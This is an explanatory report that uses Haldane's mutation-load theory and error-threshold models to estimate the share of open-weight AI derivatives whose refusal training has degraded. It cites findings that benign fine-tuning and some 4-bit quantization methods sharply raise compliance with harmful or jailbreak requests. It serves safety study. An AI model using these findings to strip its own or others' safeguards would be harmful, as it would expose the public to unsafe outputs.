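# Haldane's mutation load and the share of unsafe derivatives among open AI models

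## What is mutation load, and what counts as a degraded AI derivative?

Mutation load is the fraction by which recurrent harmful mutations lower a population's average fitness below that of its unmutated type. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1937 that this loss depends on how often harmful mutations arise and hardly at all on how harmful each one is. Something similar happens to AI models. Developers publish models that anyone may download and alter, other people publish hundreds of thousands of altered versions, and some of the alterations weaken the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. If Haldane's reasoning carries over, the share of unsafe models among those versions would depend mostly on how often alterations damage safety, and less on how heavily the damaged models are penalized.

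### Mutation, selection and the balance between them

A mutation is a change in an organism's genes that its offspring can inherit. Fitness is the average number of successors that a type of organism leaves, relative to some reference type. Selection is the process by which fitter types become a growing share of a population. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection keeps removing them while copying errors keep adding more.

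A handwritten bread recipe passed around a neighbourhood behaves the same way. Suppose one in fifty people who copy a good version mistakenly writes a tablespoon of salt instead of a teaspoon. Fewer guests ask for the recipe of a salty loaf, so a spoiled version is copied half as often as a good one. While spoiled versions are very rare, copying mistakes raise their share more than the lower demand reduces it. Once they are common, the lower demand has the larger effect and their share falls. With these numbers, the share settles at 4% of newly written copies.

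Biologists call that resting point mutation–selection balance. The load is how many fewer copies the average recipe leaves than a good one, as a percentage. In the neighbourhood, 4% of the recipes leave half as many copies as a good one, so the load is 2%.

Each copy of the recipe has a single parent. In *Mutation-Selection Balance*, Hermisson, Redner and colleagues analyse the equilibria of such populations, which geneticists call haploid. Humans and other organisms with two copies of each gene need a more complex analysis. AI models mostly do not, because a new one is usually made from a single existing one.

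### Open models and their derivatives

A language model produces text by running its input through billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that it learns during training. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes its weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Developers usually train chat models to refuse requests for help with crime or violence. Refusing depends on the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so someone who modifies them for a harmless purpose can accidentally undo this training.

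Most of this traffic goes through repositories, websites that store model files for the public. The largest is Hugging Face. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg counted 1.86 million models there in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). A model made from another is called a derivative, and the model it came from is its parent. *Model Cards*, Hugging Face's guide to documenting models, lists four kinds of derivative: fine-tune, adapter, quantized version and merge. These differ considerably in how much they change the parent.

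*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) defines fine-tuning as continuing to train a single parent model on new or specialised data. Its purpose is to change the model's behaviour. An adapter does the same with less computation, because the parent's weights stay fixed and training adjusts only a small set of extra numbers that the user loads alongside them. The most common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

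The loss of safety seems to come almost entirely from what the model learns, rather than from the training process itself. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model answer the questions in two standard training sets, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This made it only slightly less safe. Fine-tuning it on human-written answers to the same questions, which were just as benign, raised its rate of harmful responses much more.

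Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. In a 4-bit copy, every weight takes one of sixteen values, and the file shrinks to about a quarter of its size. Hugging Face, in its *Hub documentation*, encourages developers to upload such copies for people with limited computing power. Quantization is meant to preserve the parent's behaviour, and it mostly does. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their compressed copies. The 8-bit copies answered many prompts differently from the originals but complied with harmful requests about as often overall.

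The 4-bit copies were less predictable. One complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get round a model's refusals), compared with 45.0% for its parent. Another was less safe than its parent. When Kaya forced it to start with the opening words of a compliant answer, it continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the parent.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested compressed versions of six models and found some larger failures. In GGUF, the usual file format for running models on a laptop, copies at 4 bits and above shifted the refusal rate by less than 3 points. With two other 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points in 7 of 11 copies, while text quality held steady. Compression is therefore close to copying for some formats and seriously damaging for others, and a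 single "rate for quantization" would hide the difference.

A merge averages the parameters of two or more parents, so it fits badly into a model of inheritance that assumes one parent. Laufer and colleagues liken it to sexual reproduction. A plain re-upload, by contrast, only copies the parent's file. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that copying a weight file is exact and introduces no variation.

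These differences affect which models have descendants as well as which models change. In one family that Laufer and colleagues traced, an IBM model had eighteen direct children. Thirteen were quantized copies, and the only two with children of their own were fine-tunes.

### What makes a derivative degraded

"Unsafe" is too vague a label for counting models, so a workable definition compares each child model with its parent on the same harmful requests. The child is degraded if its compliance rate is at least 10 percentage points higher than the parent's, and intact otherwise.

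Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, applied this threshold to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They trained every version on ordinary, harmless data, tested each with 288 harmful requests, and used another language model to judge whether each answer refused, deflected, complied or made no sense. Ten points on that test means about 29 more requests fulfilled, and 84 of the 138 versions crossed the threshold. One Llama model refused to explain how to rob a bank before fine-tuning. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, it began to lay out a plan, while a version trained on as many school mathematics problems still refused.

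The 61% figure depends on the datasets these researchers chose, so it doesn't estimate the rate among fine-tunes that people actually upload. It also depends on the margin used to count a derivative as degraded. At 5 points, 92 of the 138 derivatives count as degraded, and at 15 points, 71 do. The effect can be large for a single model. Of the same fifteen versions of Gemma-3-12B, eight count as degraded at 5 points, four at 10 and one at 15.

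Whether a derivative counts as degraded also depends partly on chance. Cao and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run with three random seeds, arbitrary starting numbers that determine things like the order of the training examples. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, the three results fell on both sides of the 10-point line. Fraser and colleagues found that one recipe's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, a spread nearly as wide as the 10-point margin.

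The automatic judge found harm in 21.1% of replies from one of Kaya's models, while human labelling found it in 38.3%. Kaya attributes much of the gap to replies that open like a refusal, start to comply, and hit the limit of 128 tokens (word fragments) before reaching the harmful part. Cao and colleagues cut answers off at the same length, so their counts may also miss some replies that comply late.

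Because the definition compares each model with its parent, a degraded model can be safer than an intact one. Ministral-8B complied with 24.3% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, so a version that complied with 28.1% counts as intact. A Gemma version that complied with 20.1% counts as degraded because its parent complied with only 7.3%.

Later generations have to be measured against the original base model, because a faithful copy of a degraded parent would count as intact if it were compared only with that parent. Measuring against the base model also catches gradual degradation. If each of three successive fine-tunes makes the model 8 points worse, each passes a comparison with its immediate parent, but the last is 24 points worse than the base model.

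Refusing harmful requests is also only one part of safety. A model that refused everything would pass the test above but be useless. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured two failures across 21 open-weight models, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones, and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.03). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts but still complied with 11.7% of toxic ones. Truthfulness, bias and privacy need separate tests. A model can also fulfill a harmful request without giving a harmful answer. Fraser and colleagues give an example in which a fine-tuned Llama model fulfilled a request for hate speech with essentially harmless text.

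Readers can't interpret any figure for the share of degraded models without knowing the test, the judge and the margin that produced it. This doesn't make the 10-point rule a bad one.

### The correspondence and the conjecture

With both halves defined, the terms of population genetics line up with those of open models as follows.

| Symbol | In biology | Among open models |
|---|---|---|
| – | Normal and harmful variants | Intact and degraded models |
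| – | Generation | One round of derivation, from parent to child |
| – | Fitness | Average number of successors a type of model leaves, relative to a reference type |
| u | Mutation rate | Degrading rate: the probability that a derivation from an intact parent yields a degraded model |
| v | Rate of back mutation | Restoration rate: the probability that a derivation from a degraded parent yields an intact model |
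| s | Selection coefficient | Penalty: the fraction by which a degraded model leaves fewer successors than an intact one (negative if it leaves more) |
| q | Frequency of the harmful variant | Degraded share: the fraction of models in a stated population, counted at a stated stage, that are degraded |
| L | Mutation load | The fraction by which the average model leaves fewer successors than an intact one |
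| – | Mutation–selection balance | The equilibrium at which new degraded models arise as fast as the penalty removes them |
| – | Immigration of unmutated individuals | Reseeding: new intact base models that start new families |

Two entries are easy to misread. The penalty s covers anything that reduces the number of a model's successors, whether the repository deletes the model, users avoid it or developers decline to build on it. Even a large fine does not count towards s if it leaves the number of successors unchanged. The load L measures lost successors, not harm to the public. That harm depends on how many degraded models exist and what people do with them, so it is more closely related to q.

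The value of q also depends on when one counts. If degraded derivatives face any penalty, their share will be higher among new uploads, before moderators or users have reacted, than among the survivors.

The conjecture is that **at equilibrium, the degraded share q depends more on the degrading rate u than on the penalty s.** It holds if changing u by some proportion, with s fixed, moves q further than changing s by the same proportion, with u fixed. Haldane's theorem does not settle this, because it is about the mutation load L rather than q.

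This is so far an analogy, and there are reasons to doubt it. Natural mutation is random, but people choose how to alter a model, and some deliberately remove its safeguards. Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of the same parent resemble each other, in their recorded traits, more than either resembles the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. They attribute the similarity to fine-tuning pushing models in shared directions. If so, u depends on which datasets and tools are popular, and can change when those change. Textbook treatments also tend to assume a small mutation rate, whereas 84 in 138 is large.

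The conjecture appears to be new, though a limited search of preprints is weak evidence of that, and a blog or forum post may well have proposed it earlier. Several published works study similar questions. Hintze built tiny language models that reproduce by writing out the program that trains their offspring, with sampling errors as the mutations. Across three generations, 17 of 60 offspring carried an error, and every error was fatal. In the terms of the table, that is a mutation rate of about 0.28 and a penalty of 1, though the penalty applies to the ability to reproduce, not to safety. Laufer and colleagues found that, between parent and child models on Hugging Face, the licence changes 15% of the time and the task the model performs changes 23% of the time.

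The closest related work, *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026), tracks the ability to handle images as well as text. Of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text-only models, 50 produced a model with that ability, a rate of 0.218% per derivation. This is the same kind of quantity as u. Cebrian could calculate it from the labels that uploaders attach to their models. No such label records whether a model still refuses harmful requests, so estimating u for safety requires downloading and testing both the parent and the child.

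## Why does mutation load not depend on how harmful the mutation is?

A more harmful mutation does more damage to each organism that carries it, but selection also removes it sooner, so fewer organisms carry it. At equilibrium the two effects cancel. Haldane's *The Effect of Variation on Fitness* (1937) explains why. Selection then removes harmful genes exactly as fast as mutation supplies them, so the rate of removal depends only on the mutation rate. That rate determines how much fitness the species loses, because selection can only remove a gene through carriers who die early or leave fewer offspring. For example, a gene that lowers fitness by a thousandth builds up until it has a thousand times as many carriers as a lethal gene, and the total loss is the same.

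Haldane wrote that the loss is independent of the gene's effect "provided this is large enough to keep the gene rare". This requires selection to be much stronger than mutation, which is nearly always true of a single gene but may well be false of open models.

### One dominant gene, step by step

Humans inherit one copy of each gene from each parent, and a harmful variant is dominant if a single copy is enough to cause harm. Haldane considered a population of N individuals in which each normal copy turns into a harmful dominant one with probability u per generation. Let x be the fraction of individuals who carry the harmful variant, and s the fraction by which it lowers their fitness. Individuals with two harmful copies are rare enough to ignore.

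The population has 2N copies of the gene, and xN of them are already harmful. Mutation therefore adds u(2 − x)N harmful copies per generation, while selection removes sxN. Setting the two equal gives

x = 2u / (s + u), which is close to 2u/s when s is much larger than u.

The load is the fraction of carriers multiplied by what each of them loses:

L = sx ≈ 2u.

The s cancels. The 2 appears because each individual has two copies of the gene that can mutate. The numbers below assume a mutation rate of one in a million.

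| Fitness lost by each carrier (s) | Carriers per million individuals | Fitness lost by the species (L) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (lethal) | 2 | 2 in a million |
| 1% | 200 | 2 in a million |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 2 in a million |

The first and last rows are Haldane's own examples. The middle column corresponds to the degraded share q among open models. Its values vary a thousandfold, but the load stays the same.

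The approximation gets worse as s falls towards u. At s = 10u, the formula gives a population with 18% carriers and a load 9% below 2u. For a natural gene, an s of 10u would be a reduction in fitness of one in a hundred thousand, far too small to measure. For open models, where u may be a large fraction, even a severe penalty might not be ten times u.

Ishii and Matsuda (1985), in *Extension of the Haldane-Muller principle of mutation load*, calculated how much average fitness (on a logarithmic scale) falls when selection is weaker than this and the mutation rate rises slightly. They assumed an infinite population of organisms with one parent each. The fall per unit of extra mutation is one minus the ratio of the rate at which new mutations take over the whole population to the rate at which they arise. The ratio is 0 when selection keeps every harmful mutation rare, because none takes over,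 and fitness then falls by the full amount of the extra mutation, as Haldane found. If selection is so weak that mutations take over as fast as they arise, the ratio is 1 and extra mutation does not lower fitness.

### Recessive genes, single parents and back mutation

A recessive variant harms only individuals who have two copies of it. Here Haldane found a load of u instead of 2u, because each individual that selection removes carries two harmful copies. If u is one in a million and the variant reduces the fitness of affected individuals by 1%, one individual in 10,000 is affected and the species loses one millionth of its fitness. Genes on the X chromosome give a load of 1.5u, and dominant genes in inbred populations give between u and 2u. A gene that is almost recessive, but slightly harms people with one copy, behaves nearly like a dominant one, since people with one copy far outnumber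 people with two. The load can therefore vary by a factor of two with how a gene is inherited, but it hardly depends on how harmful the gene is.

For organisms with a single parent there is an even shorter proof, which *Phenotypic Mutation Rates and the Abundance of Abnormal Proteins in Yeast* sets out. It follows only the best type. Call that type's fitness W₀, the population's average fitness W, and the probability that an offspring of the best type is a mutant u. From one generation to the next, the best type's share of the population changes by a factor of (1 − u)W₀/W. At equilibrium its share is constant, so the factor must be 1, and

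W = (1 − u)W₀.

The load is therefore exactly u. The mutants' fitness doesn't appear in the calculation, so the load is the same however many kinds of mutant there are.

This proof assumes that the best type still exists and that mutants never turn back into it. Haldane also considered back mutation, using a recessive gene under very weak selection. Normal copies mutate at a rate of 7 in 100,000, harmful copies revert at 18 in 100,000, and affected individuals lose 16 parts in 100,000 of their fitness. Without reversion, 7/16 of the population would be affected and the load would equal the mutation rate. With reversion, 1/16 is affected and the load falls to a seventh of that rate. Reversion has such a large effect here only because selection is about as weak as mutation. If the fitness loss were much larger than both mutation rates, the load would return to u.

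Hermisson and colleagues reached a more general version of the same conclusion. When back mutation matters, the load depends on the mutants' fitness and tends to be lower when they are fitter. Back mutation is rare compared with the penalty in most genes, but retraining a degraded open model to refuse again may not be.

Haldane also described a kind of variation for which the loss of fitness depends entirely on the strength of selection. When individuals with one copy of each variant are fitter than those with two copies of either, selection preserves both variants indefinitely. If the two uniform types are 1% and 10% less fit than the mixed one, the species loses 0.92% of its fitness, more than four thousand times the loss from the dominant gene in the table. The mutation rate barely affects this figure. Mutation load is independent of how harmful the mutation is because mutation and selection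 balance each other, so variation that persists for another reason needs its own calculation.

### Many genes at once

A loss of two in a million is negligible, but a genome has tens of thousands of genes. If they affect fitness independently, the population's average fitness is the product of the averages for each gene. Whitlock and Bürger (2004), in *Fixation of New Mutations in Small Populations*, give the result as

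W ≈ e^(−U), so L ≈ 1 − e^(−U),

where U is the average number of new harmful mutations per individual per generation, and the mutation-free type has a fitness of 1. The exponential comes from chance. If mutations strike at random, U per individual on average, then e^(−U) is the fraction of newborns that escape without any. A U of 0.1 gives a load of 9.5%.

Haldane used this reasoning to estimate the load in fruit flies from laboratory counts of lethal mutations. The X chromosome acquired one in about 0.3% of generations, and one of the large ordinary chromosomes in about 0.4%. Mutations that were harmful but not lethal seemed to be twice as common. Nobody knew how harmful they were, but the theorem didn't require that information, so he added them in and got a total of about 4%. For humans, he guessed that removing every seriously harmful gene would raise fitness by about 10%, though it might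 also leave the species less able to adapt to a new environment. He saw the loss as what a species gives up in exchange for the variability that evolution probably requires.

The lecture notes *Population Genetics and Evolution (2018)* show how s cancels when an individual can carry many mutations. Suppose each one costs s. At equilibrium the average individual carries U/s of them, so its total loss is U, whatever s is. (This is on a logarithmic scale, which is why the answer is U and not 1 − e^(−U).)

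The number of mutation-free individuals does depend on s, however. It is about Ne^(−U/s) in a population of N. With U at 0.1 and s at 1%, a population of a million has about 45 of them. At s = 0.1% it has none. If each individual has a single parent and there is no back mutation, the mutation-free type can't return after it dies out. The next best type takes its place until it dies out too, and fitness keeps falling. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet. Open models have some protection against it, since the original file doesn't disappear when its descendants get worse, as long as somebody keeps a copy.

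Chance matters in small populations even without the ratchet. Whitlock and Bürger report that the load from mutations still in circulation settles at the standard value once the effective population size multiplied by s exceeds about 5. For a mutation that reduces fitness by 1%, that means an effective population of more than about 500. In smaller populations, harmful mutations can also spread to every individual by chance, which adds a loss of fitness that depends on s.

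### Muller's genetic deaths

The American geneticist Hermann Muller gave the load its name in *Our load of mutations* (1950). Every new harmful mutation eventually disappears from the population when a carrier dies or fails to reproduce because of it. Muller called each such event a genetic death. A lethal dominant mutation causes one in its first carrier. A mutation that reduces fitness by 0.1% passes through about a thousand carriers, each with an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of genetic death, so it also causes about one on average. A fully recessive mutation causes half a genetic death on average, because each death removes two copies.

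In *Fitness, Mutational Load, and Eugenics*, the philosopher Matthew Maxwell retells Muller's example of a delivery company that buys two trucks a year. The fleet settles at six trucks if each lasts three years and at twenty if each lasts ten, but in both cases the company scraps two trucks a year.

The fleet corresponds to the harmful mutations in circulation, and the scrapped trucks to the genetic deaths. Maxwell notes that Muller's "load" is best read as the size of the fleet, meaning the number of harmful mutations an average person carries, which Muller put at eight. Haldane's loss of fitness corresponds to the scrapping. The number of harmful genes in a population depends on selection, just as the size of the fleet depends on how long a truck lasts, but writers who use "load" for both the number of mutations and the loss of fitness can easily conclude that it doesn't.

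The principle also applies only once a population reaches equilibrium. In the earlier example of a dominant gene with a mutation rate of one in a million, a new treatment might reduce each carrier's loss of fitness from 10% to 1%. At first there would still be 20 carriers per million, so the load would drop by 90%. The gene would then slowly become more common. After a few hundred generations there would be 200 carriers per million, and the load would be back to its original level. Recessive genes take much longer. In an earlier paper, *The Rate of Spontaneous Mutation of a Human Gene*, Haldane warned that they return to equilibrium "with extreme slowness" after any disturbance.

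Muller concluded from this that medicine only postpones genetic deaths, and that the alternative was deliberate control over who reproduces. Maxwell rejects much of his reasoning. Type 1 diabetes used to be fatal in childhood, but people with it now have nearly as many children as anyone else. Relaxed selection will make such conditions more common, but a gene that no longer reduces fitness adds nothing to the load.

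### The missing mutation-free individual

All these calculations compare the population with an individual who has no harmful mutations. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky said in 1957 that such a person would perhaps be a superman, and a mutation-free fly a superfly, but pointed out that neither had ever existed.

Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020) quantify this objection in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*. They were answering an argument that most human DNA must be useless, because more functional DNA would mean more places for harmful mutations, a higher load, and more children needed to make up for it. If 5% of the genome is functional, then under the standard theory a mutation-free person is 4.95 times as fit as the average. But the probability of being mutation-free is about e^(−320), or one in 10^139.

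They proposed comparing the average person with the fittest one likely to occur in a population of a billion. The logarithm of fitness follows a bell curve, so that person is about five standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation is √(nus), where n is the number of functional sites, u is the mutation rate at each, and s is the reduction in fitness from having two copies of a mutation. With average fitness set to 1, the fittest person's fitness is as follows.

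| Cost of a mutation (s) | 5% of genome functional | 10% functional | 100% functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.22 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.88 |
| 0.01 | 1.56 | 1.88 | 7.39 |
| Mutation-free person, for comparison | 4.95 | 24.45 | 7.9 × 10^13 |

Measured this way, the load depends heavily on s. With 5% of the genome functional, the average person's fitness is 5% below that of the fittest at the smallest of the three values of s and 36% below at the largest. The standard theory gives 80% for all three. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues conclude that load calculations that ignore s are unrealistic for humans and have influenced the field "for far too long".

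Their algebra is consistent with Haldane's. They disagree with him about which comparison is informative about a real population, and other biologists have defended his. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection (2025)* argues that even experts have badly misunderstood the theory. It holds that the relevant maximum fitness is extrapolated from the bulk of the population, and that no actual individual has to reach it.

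Matheson, Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance*, accept the comparison with the fittest living person but dispute the small loads. Estimates from human genetic data suggest that a single copy of a new mutation reduces fitness by 0.9% to 2.9% on average, whereas the largest reduction in the table is 0.5% for one copy, or 1% for two. The earlier calculation also treated mutations as independent, but children inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, which makes harmful mutations harder to remove. In their simulations of 20,000 people with two to ten new harmful mutations per birth, two people typically differed in fitness by 15% to 40%. The loads may therefore be large, but they still depend on s, because both sides' formulas contain s when the reference is the fittest living person.

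Galeota-Sprung and colleagues concede that the objection is much weaker for simpler organisms and that Haldane's theory may be appropriate for many microbes. The bacterium *E. coli* acquires only about one harmful mutation per 10,000 divisions. If each mutation reduces fitness by 0.1%, about 90% of the bacteria have none, so the mutation-free type is the most common.

Open models are closer to the bacteria than to humans in this respect, because the reference type, an intact model, is common. Even in the experiments of Cao and colleagues, where most fine-tunes crossed the 10-point line, 54 of 138 stayed intact. If safety had hundreds of separate components that fine-tuning could damage, a model with all of them undamaged might be as hard to find as a mutation-free human. Classifying models only as intact or degraded avoids this problem but ignores how badly a model is degraded.

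### Absolute and relative fitness

The standard formula gives a load for humans that seems impossibly high. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* (Bergen, 2015) uses an estimate of 2.2 new harmful mutations per person, which puts average fitness at e^(−2.2), or 11% of the mutation-free level. If mutations lower fitness by killing offspring, 89% of children die of them, and each woman has to bear about 18 children to keep the population steady. Women don't have that many on average, yet the human population has grown.

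One way to avoid this problem is to treat fitness as relative. Under hard selection, a mutation reduces its carrier's chances by a fixed amount, regardless of its competitors. Under soft selection, food or space determines the number of survivors, and mutations only affect which individuals survive. Maxwell borrows an example from the geneticist Bruce Wallace about bears that need dens for the winter. When there are too few dens, an aggressive bear gets one and a passive bear may not, but being passive does no harm when there are enough for every bear.

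Wallace used this distinction to criticize a calculation by Muller. Western couples in 1950 had about 2.3 children, who Muller assumed were the survivors of about three conceptions. Doubling the load would cut the survival rate from 0.8 to 0.6 and leave 1.8 children per couple, too few to replace their parents. Wallace objected that people adjust the number of children they have to suit their circumstances, especially where they have birth control, so a lost conception needn't mean a smaller family.

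Soft selection doesn't remove the problem entirely. Bergen points out that many mutations probably disrupt an embryo's development regardless of how its competitors are doing. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, add that models based on relative fitness implicitly assume an unlimited supply of offspring for selection to discard, while the supply in real populations is limited.

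Haldane observed that a species' average fitness has to be very close to 1 over any long period, since at 1.01 the population would grow about 21,000-fold in a thousand generations. The load therefore means that the unmutated type must have a fitness above 1, and Haldane was not predicting that loaded populations shrink. A population made up entirely of the unmutated type would grow until it ran short of resources, and its fitness would then fall back to 1.

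The load among open models is also relative. A load of 20% wouldn't mean that 20% fewer models get made, because a developer who avoids a degraded model will usually build on another. Selection of this kind is soft, so the penalty s may vary, although the theorem treats it as constant. Developers can only turn down a degraded model if an intact one suits them as well. Where none does, the penalty may disappear, just as it does for the passive bear when there are dens to spare.

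### Mutations that make each other worse

The formula e^(−U) assumes that each mutation reduces fitness by the same percentage, however many others the individual has. Mutations could instead make each other's effects worse, which biologists call synergistic epistasis. Individuals with the most mutations then have especially low fitness, so each death removes more mutations and the population needs fewer deaths to stay at equilibrium.

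Bergen analysed a simple case in which every mutation subtracts the same amount, s, from fitness, so each additional mutation removes a larger share of the fitness that remains. For small s, the load becomes U/(U + 1). At U = 2.2 mutations per person, that is 69%, compared with 89% under the standard formula, and each adult needs about three offspring instead of nine. The load also depends somewhat on s. It rises back to the standard value as mutations approach lethality, because an individual that dies of its first mutation can't accumulate a second.

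The evidence for such interactions is mixed. Experiments on flies and microbes have found some mutations that worsen each other's effects and others that weaken them, and the interactions were often small or statistically insignificant. Many researchers concluded that synergy does little to reduce the load. Bergen replies that the usual test can miss synergy. In three early fruit fly experiments, the subtracting model fitted the data as well as the standard one, because the two models differ clearly only at low fitness, and few of the flies were that unfit. *Negative selection in humans and fruit flies involves synergistic epistasis*, by Sohail, Vakhrusheva and colleagues, gives more direct support and reports signs of synergy in both species.

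This dispute matters much less for populations in which each member has one parent. Synergy reduces the load in humans and flies because mating keeps reshuffling mutations, which produces some offspring with unusually many of them. Without mating, the proof from the best type still applies. The best type loses the same fraction of its offspring to mutation however badly the mutants fare, so average fitness is e^(−U) of the best type's, with or without synergy. This result applies to fine-tunes and quantized copies, but not to merges, which can combine damage from two lineages or dilute the damage in one with intact weights from the other.

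## Does the share of degraded derivatives depend on the penalty?

Yes, the degraded share falls as the penalty rises. If degraded models never regain their safety, their share at equilibrium is u/s, the degrading rate divided by the penalty, so doubling the penalty or halving the degrading rate halves the share. Haldane's theorem is about the load, which doesn't depend on the penalty because it is the share times the penalty, and the penalty cancels. The theorem doesn't imply that penalties barely affect the share of unsafe models.

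Part of the conjecture still holds, though. Penalties are limited in ways that the degrading rate isn't, and they lose most of their effect when degradation is very common.

### From one generation to the next

Let p be the intact share of newly made models and q = 1 − p the degraded share. An intact model leaves one successor on average and a degraded model leaves 1 − s, so the average model leaves

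p + (1 − s)q = 1 − sq.

Suppose that nobody restores degraded models. Intact models then come only from intact parents, and a fraction u of those parents' derivatives are degraded. The intact share in the next generation is

p′ = p(1 − u) / (1 − sq).

At equilibrium p′ equals p. As long as some intact models remain, both sides can be divided by p, which leaves 1 − sq = 1 − u. Therefore

sq = u, and q = u/s.

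The first result is the load and the second is the share. In the recipe example from the start of the report, u = 0.02 and s = 0.5. Of 100 new copies, 96 are good and 4 are spoiled. The good copies leave 96 successors, of which 1.92 are newly spoiled, and the spoiled copies leave 2 successors, both spoiled. In total, 3.92 of the 98 successors are spoiled, which is again 4%.

According to *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), the formula for q holds for organisms with a single parent and holds approximately for dominant genes in organisms with two copies of each gene.

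The penalty, s, matters because it determines how long damage lasts. When u is small, a degraded line lasts for about 1/s generations. Hintze's self-replicating language models show both extremes. Fatal errors in the bare program never spread beyond the first model that carried them. Hintze then added comments to the program, which the computer copies but never runs. One model miscopied "ever" as "evs." in a comment, and all 20 of its children carried the misprint, as did all 20 children of one of them.

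The table keeps the degrading rate at 2% and varies the penalty. The third column applies if the penalty takes the form of deletion before anyone can build on the model.

| Penalty (s) | Degraded share of new models (q) | Degraded share of survivors | Load (sq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 18.4% | 2% |
| 0.04 | 50% | 49.0% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 100% | 2% |

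The load is the same in every row, as Haldane's theorem requires, but the degraded share of new models ranges from 2% to 100%.

### What is left of the conjecture

In the formula q = u/s, q is equally sensitive to proportional changes in u and s, contrary to the conjecture that it responds more to u. With u at 2% and s at 0.1, 20% of new models are degraded. Better fine-tuning tools that halved u to 1% would lower the share to 10%, as would stricter moderation that doubled s to 0.2.

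A penalty can't exceed 1, because a model can't leave fewer than zero successors. Even if moderators deleted every degraded model on the day it appeared, a fraction u of the derivations from intact parents would still produce degraded models. Stricter moderation therefore can't bring the degraded share of new models below u, and reducing it further requires lowering the degrading rate.

This floor applies to new models and disappears in a count of survivors. Of the models that get past the penalty, the degraded share is

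(1 − s)q / (1 − sq) = u(1 − s) / (s(1 − u)),

which is zero when s = 1. A repository that screened every upload perfectly could have a spotless public catalogue while most of the files people sent it were degraded.

Counting survivors also changes whether u or the penalty, s, matters more. At u = 0.02 and s = 0.1, 18.4% of survivors are degraded. Halving u reduces that share to 9.1%, and doubling s reduces it to 8.2%. At s = 0.5, halving u reduces the share from 2.0% to 1.0%, and doubling s reduces it to zero. Among survivors, the penalty has the larger proportional effect whenever s is greater than u, which is the opposite of the conjecture.

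In his 1937 paper, reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers* (1990), Haldane insisted on counting individuals at the same stage of the life cycle, such as birth or maturity. For open models, the natural stages are upload and survival after moderation.

### When the penalty is no larger than the degrading rate

In the last row of the table, the penalty s equals the degrading rate u, and no intact models remain. For smaller penalties, u/s exceeds 100%, but the share can't, so it stays at 100%. An intact model leaves 1 − u intact successors, and a degraded one leaves 1 − s degraded successors. If s is smaller than u, the number of degraded models therefore grows faster than the number of intact ones, even though each degraded model is less popular.

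Haldane's theorem then no longer applies. Every model is degraded, so the load equals the penalty, s. At a penalty of 0.01, the load is 1%, half the degrading rate. The share of degraded models no longer depends on the penalty or the degrading rate.

Biologists call this point the error threshold. The chemist Manfred Eigen described it in 1971 while studying how the first self-copying molecules could have preserved information despite frequent errors. His theory developed separately from population genetics, but *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* (Wilke, 2005) showed that the two are mathematically equivalent for organisms with a single parent.

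*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) derives the threshold using just two types. A type's replacement rate is its fitness multiplied by the fraction of its offspring that escape mutation, and the fitter type persists only while it has the higher replacement rate. For open models, the replacement rate is 1 − u for intact models and 1 − s for degraded ones, so the threshold is at u = s.

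The decline towards the threshold is gradual, despite the name "error catastrophe". With s at 0.1, the intact share falls from 80% at u = 0.02 to 50% at 0.05 and 10% at 0.09. Bull and colleagues stress that crossing the threshold does not mean extinction, since the population carries on with the less fit type. A repository past the threshold could likewise be as busy as ever. Bull and colleagues also noted that nobody had yet demonstrated an error threshold in a real population, so the evidence for it was mathematical.

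The threshold is sharp only in an infinite population. According to Bull and colleagues, a finite population behaves similarly if its effective size multiplied by the mutation rate is well above 1. For a family of 50 derivatives with a degrading rate of 2%, the product is at most 1, so chance could easily determine whether the intact line survives. Many families are also only a few generations deep, which may be too few to approach equilibrium.

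#### Deleting some degraded models but not others

A penalty of 1 seems to rule the threshold out, since a deleted model has no successors to take over. Wilke similarly argued that viruses can't have an error threshold where some mutations are lethal. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, disagreed. Wilke had relied on a proof that arranged genotypes in a chain and allowed mutation only between neighbours. When Takeuchi and Hogeweg let several sites mutate at once and scattered lethal combinations among the genotypes, they found that a high proportion of lethal mutants could create a threshold where there had been none.

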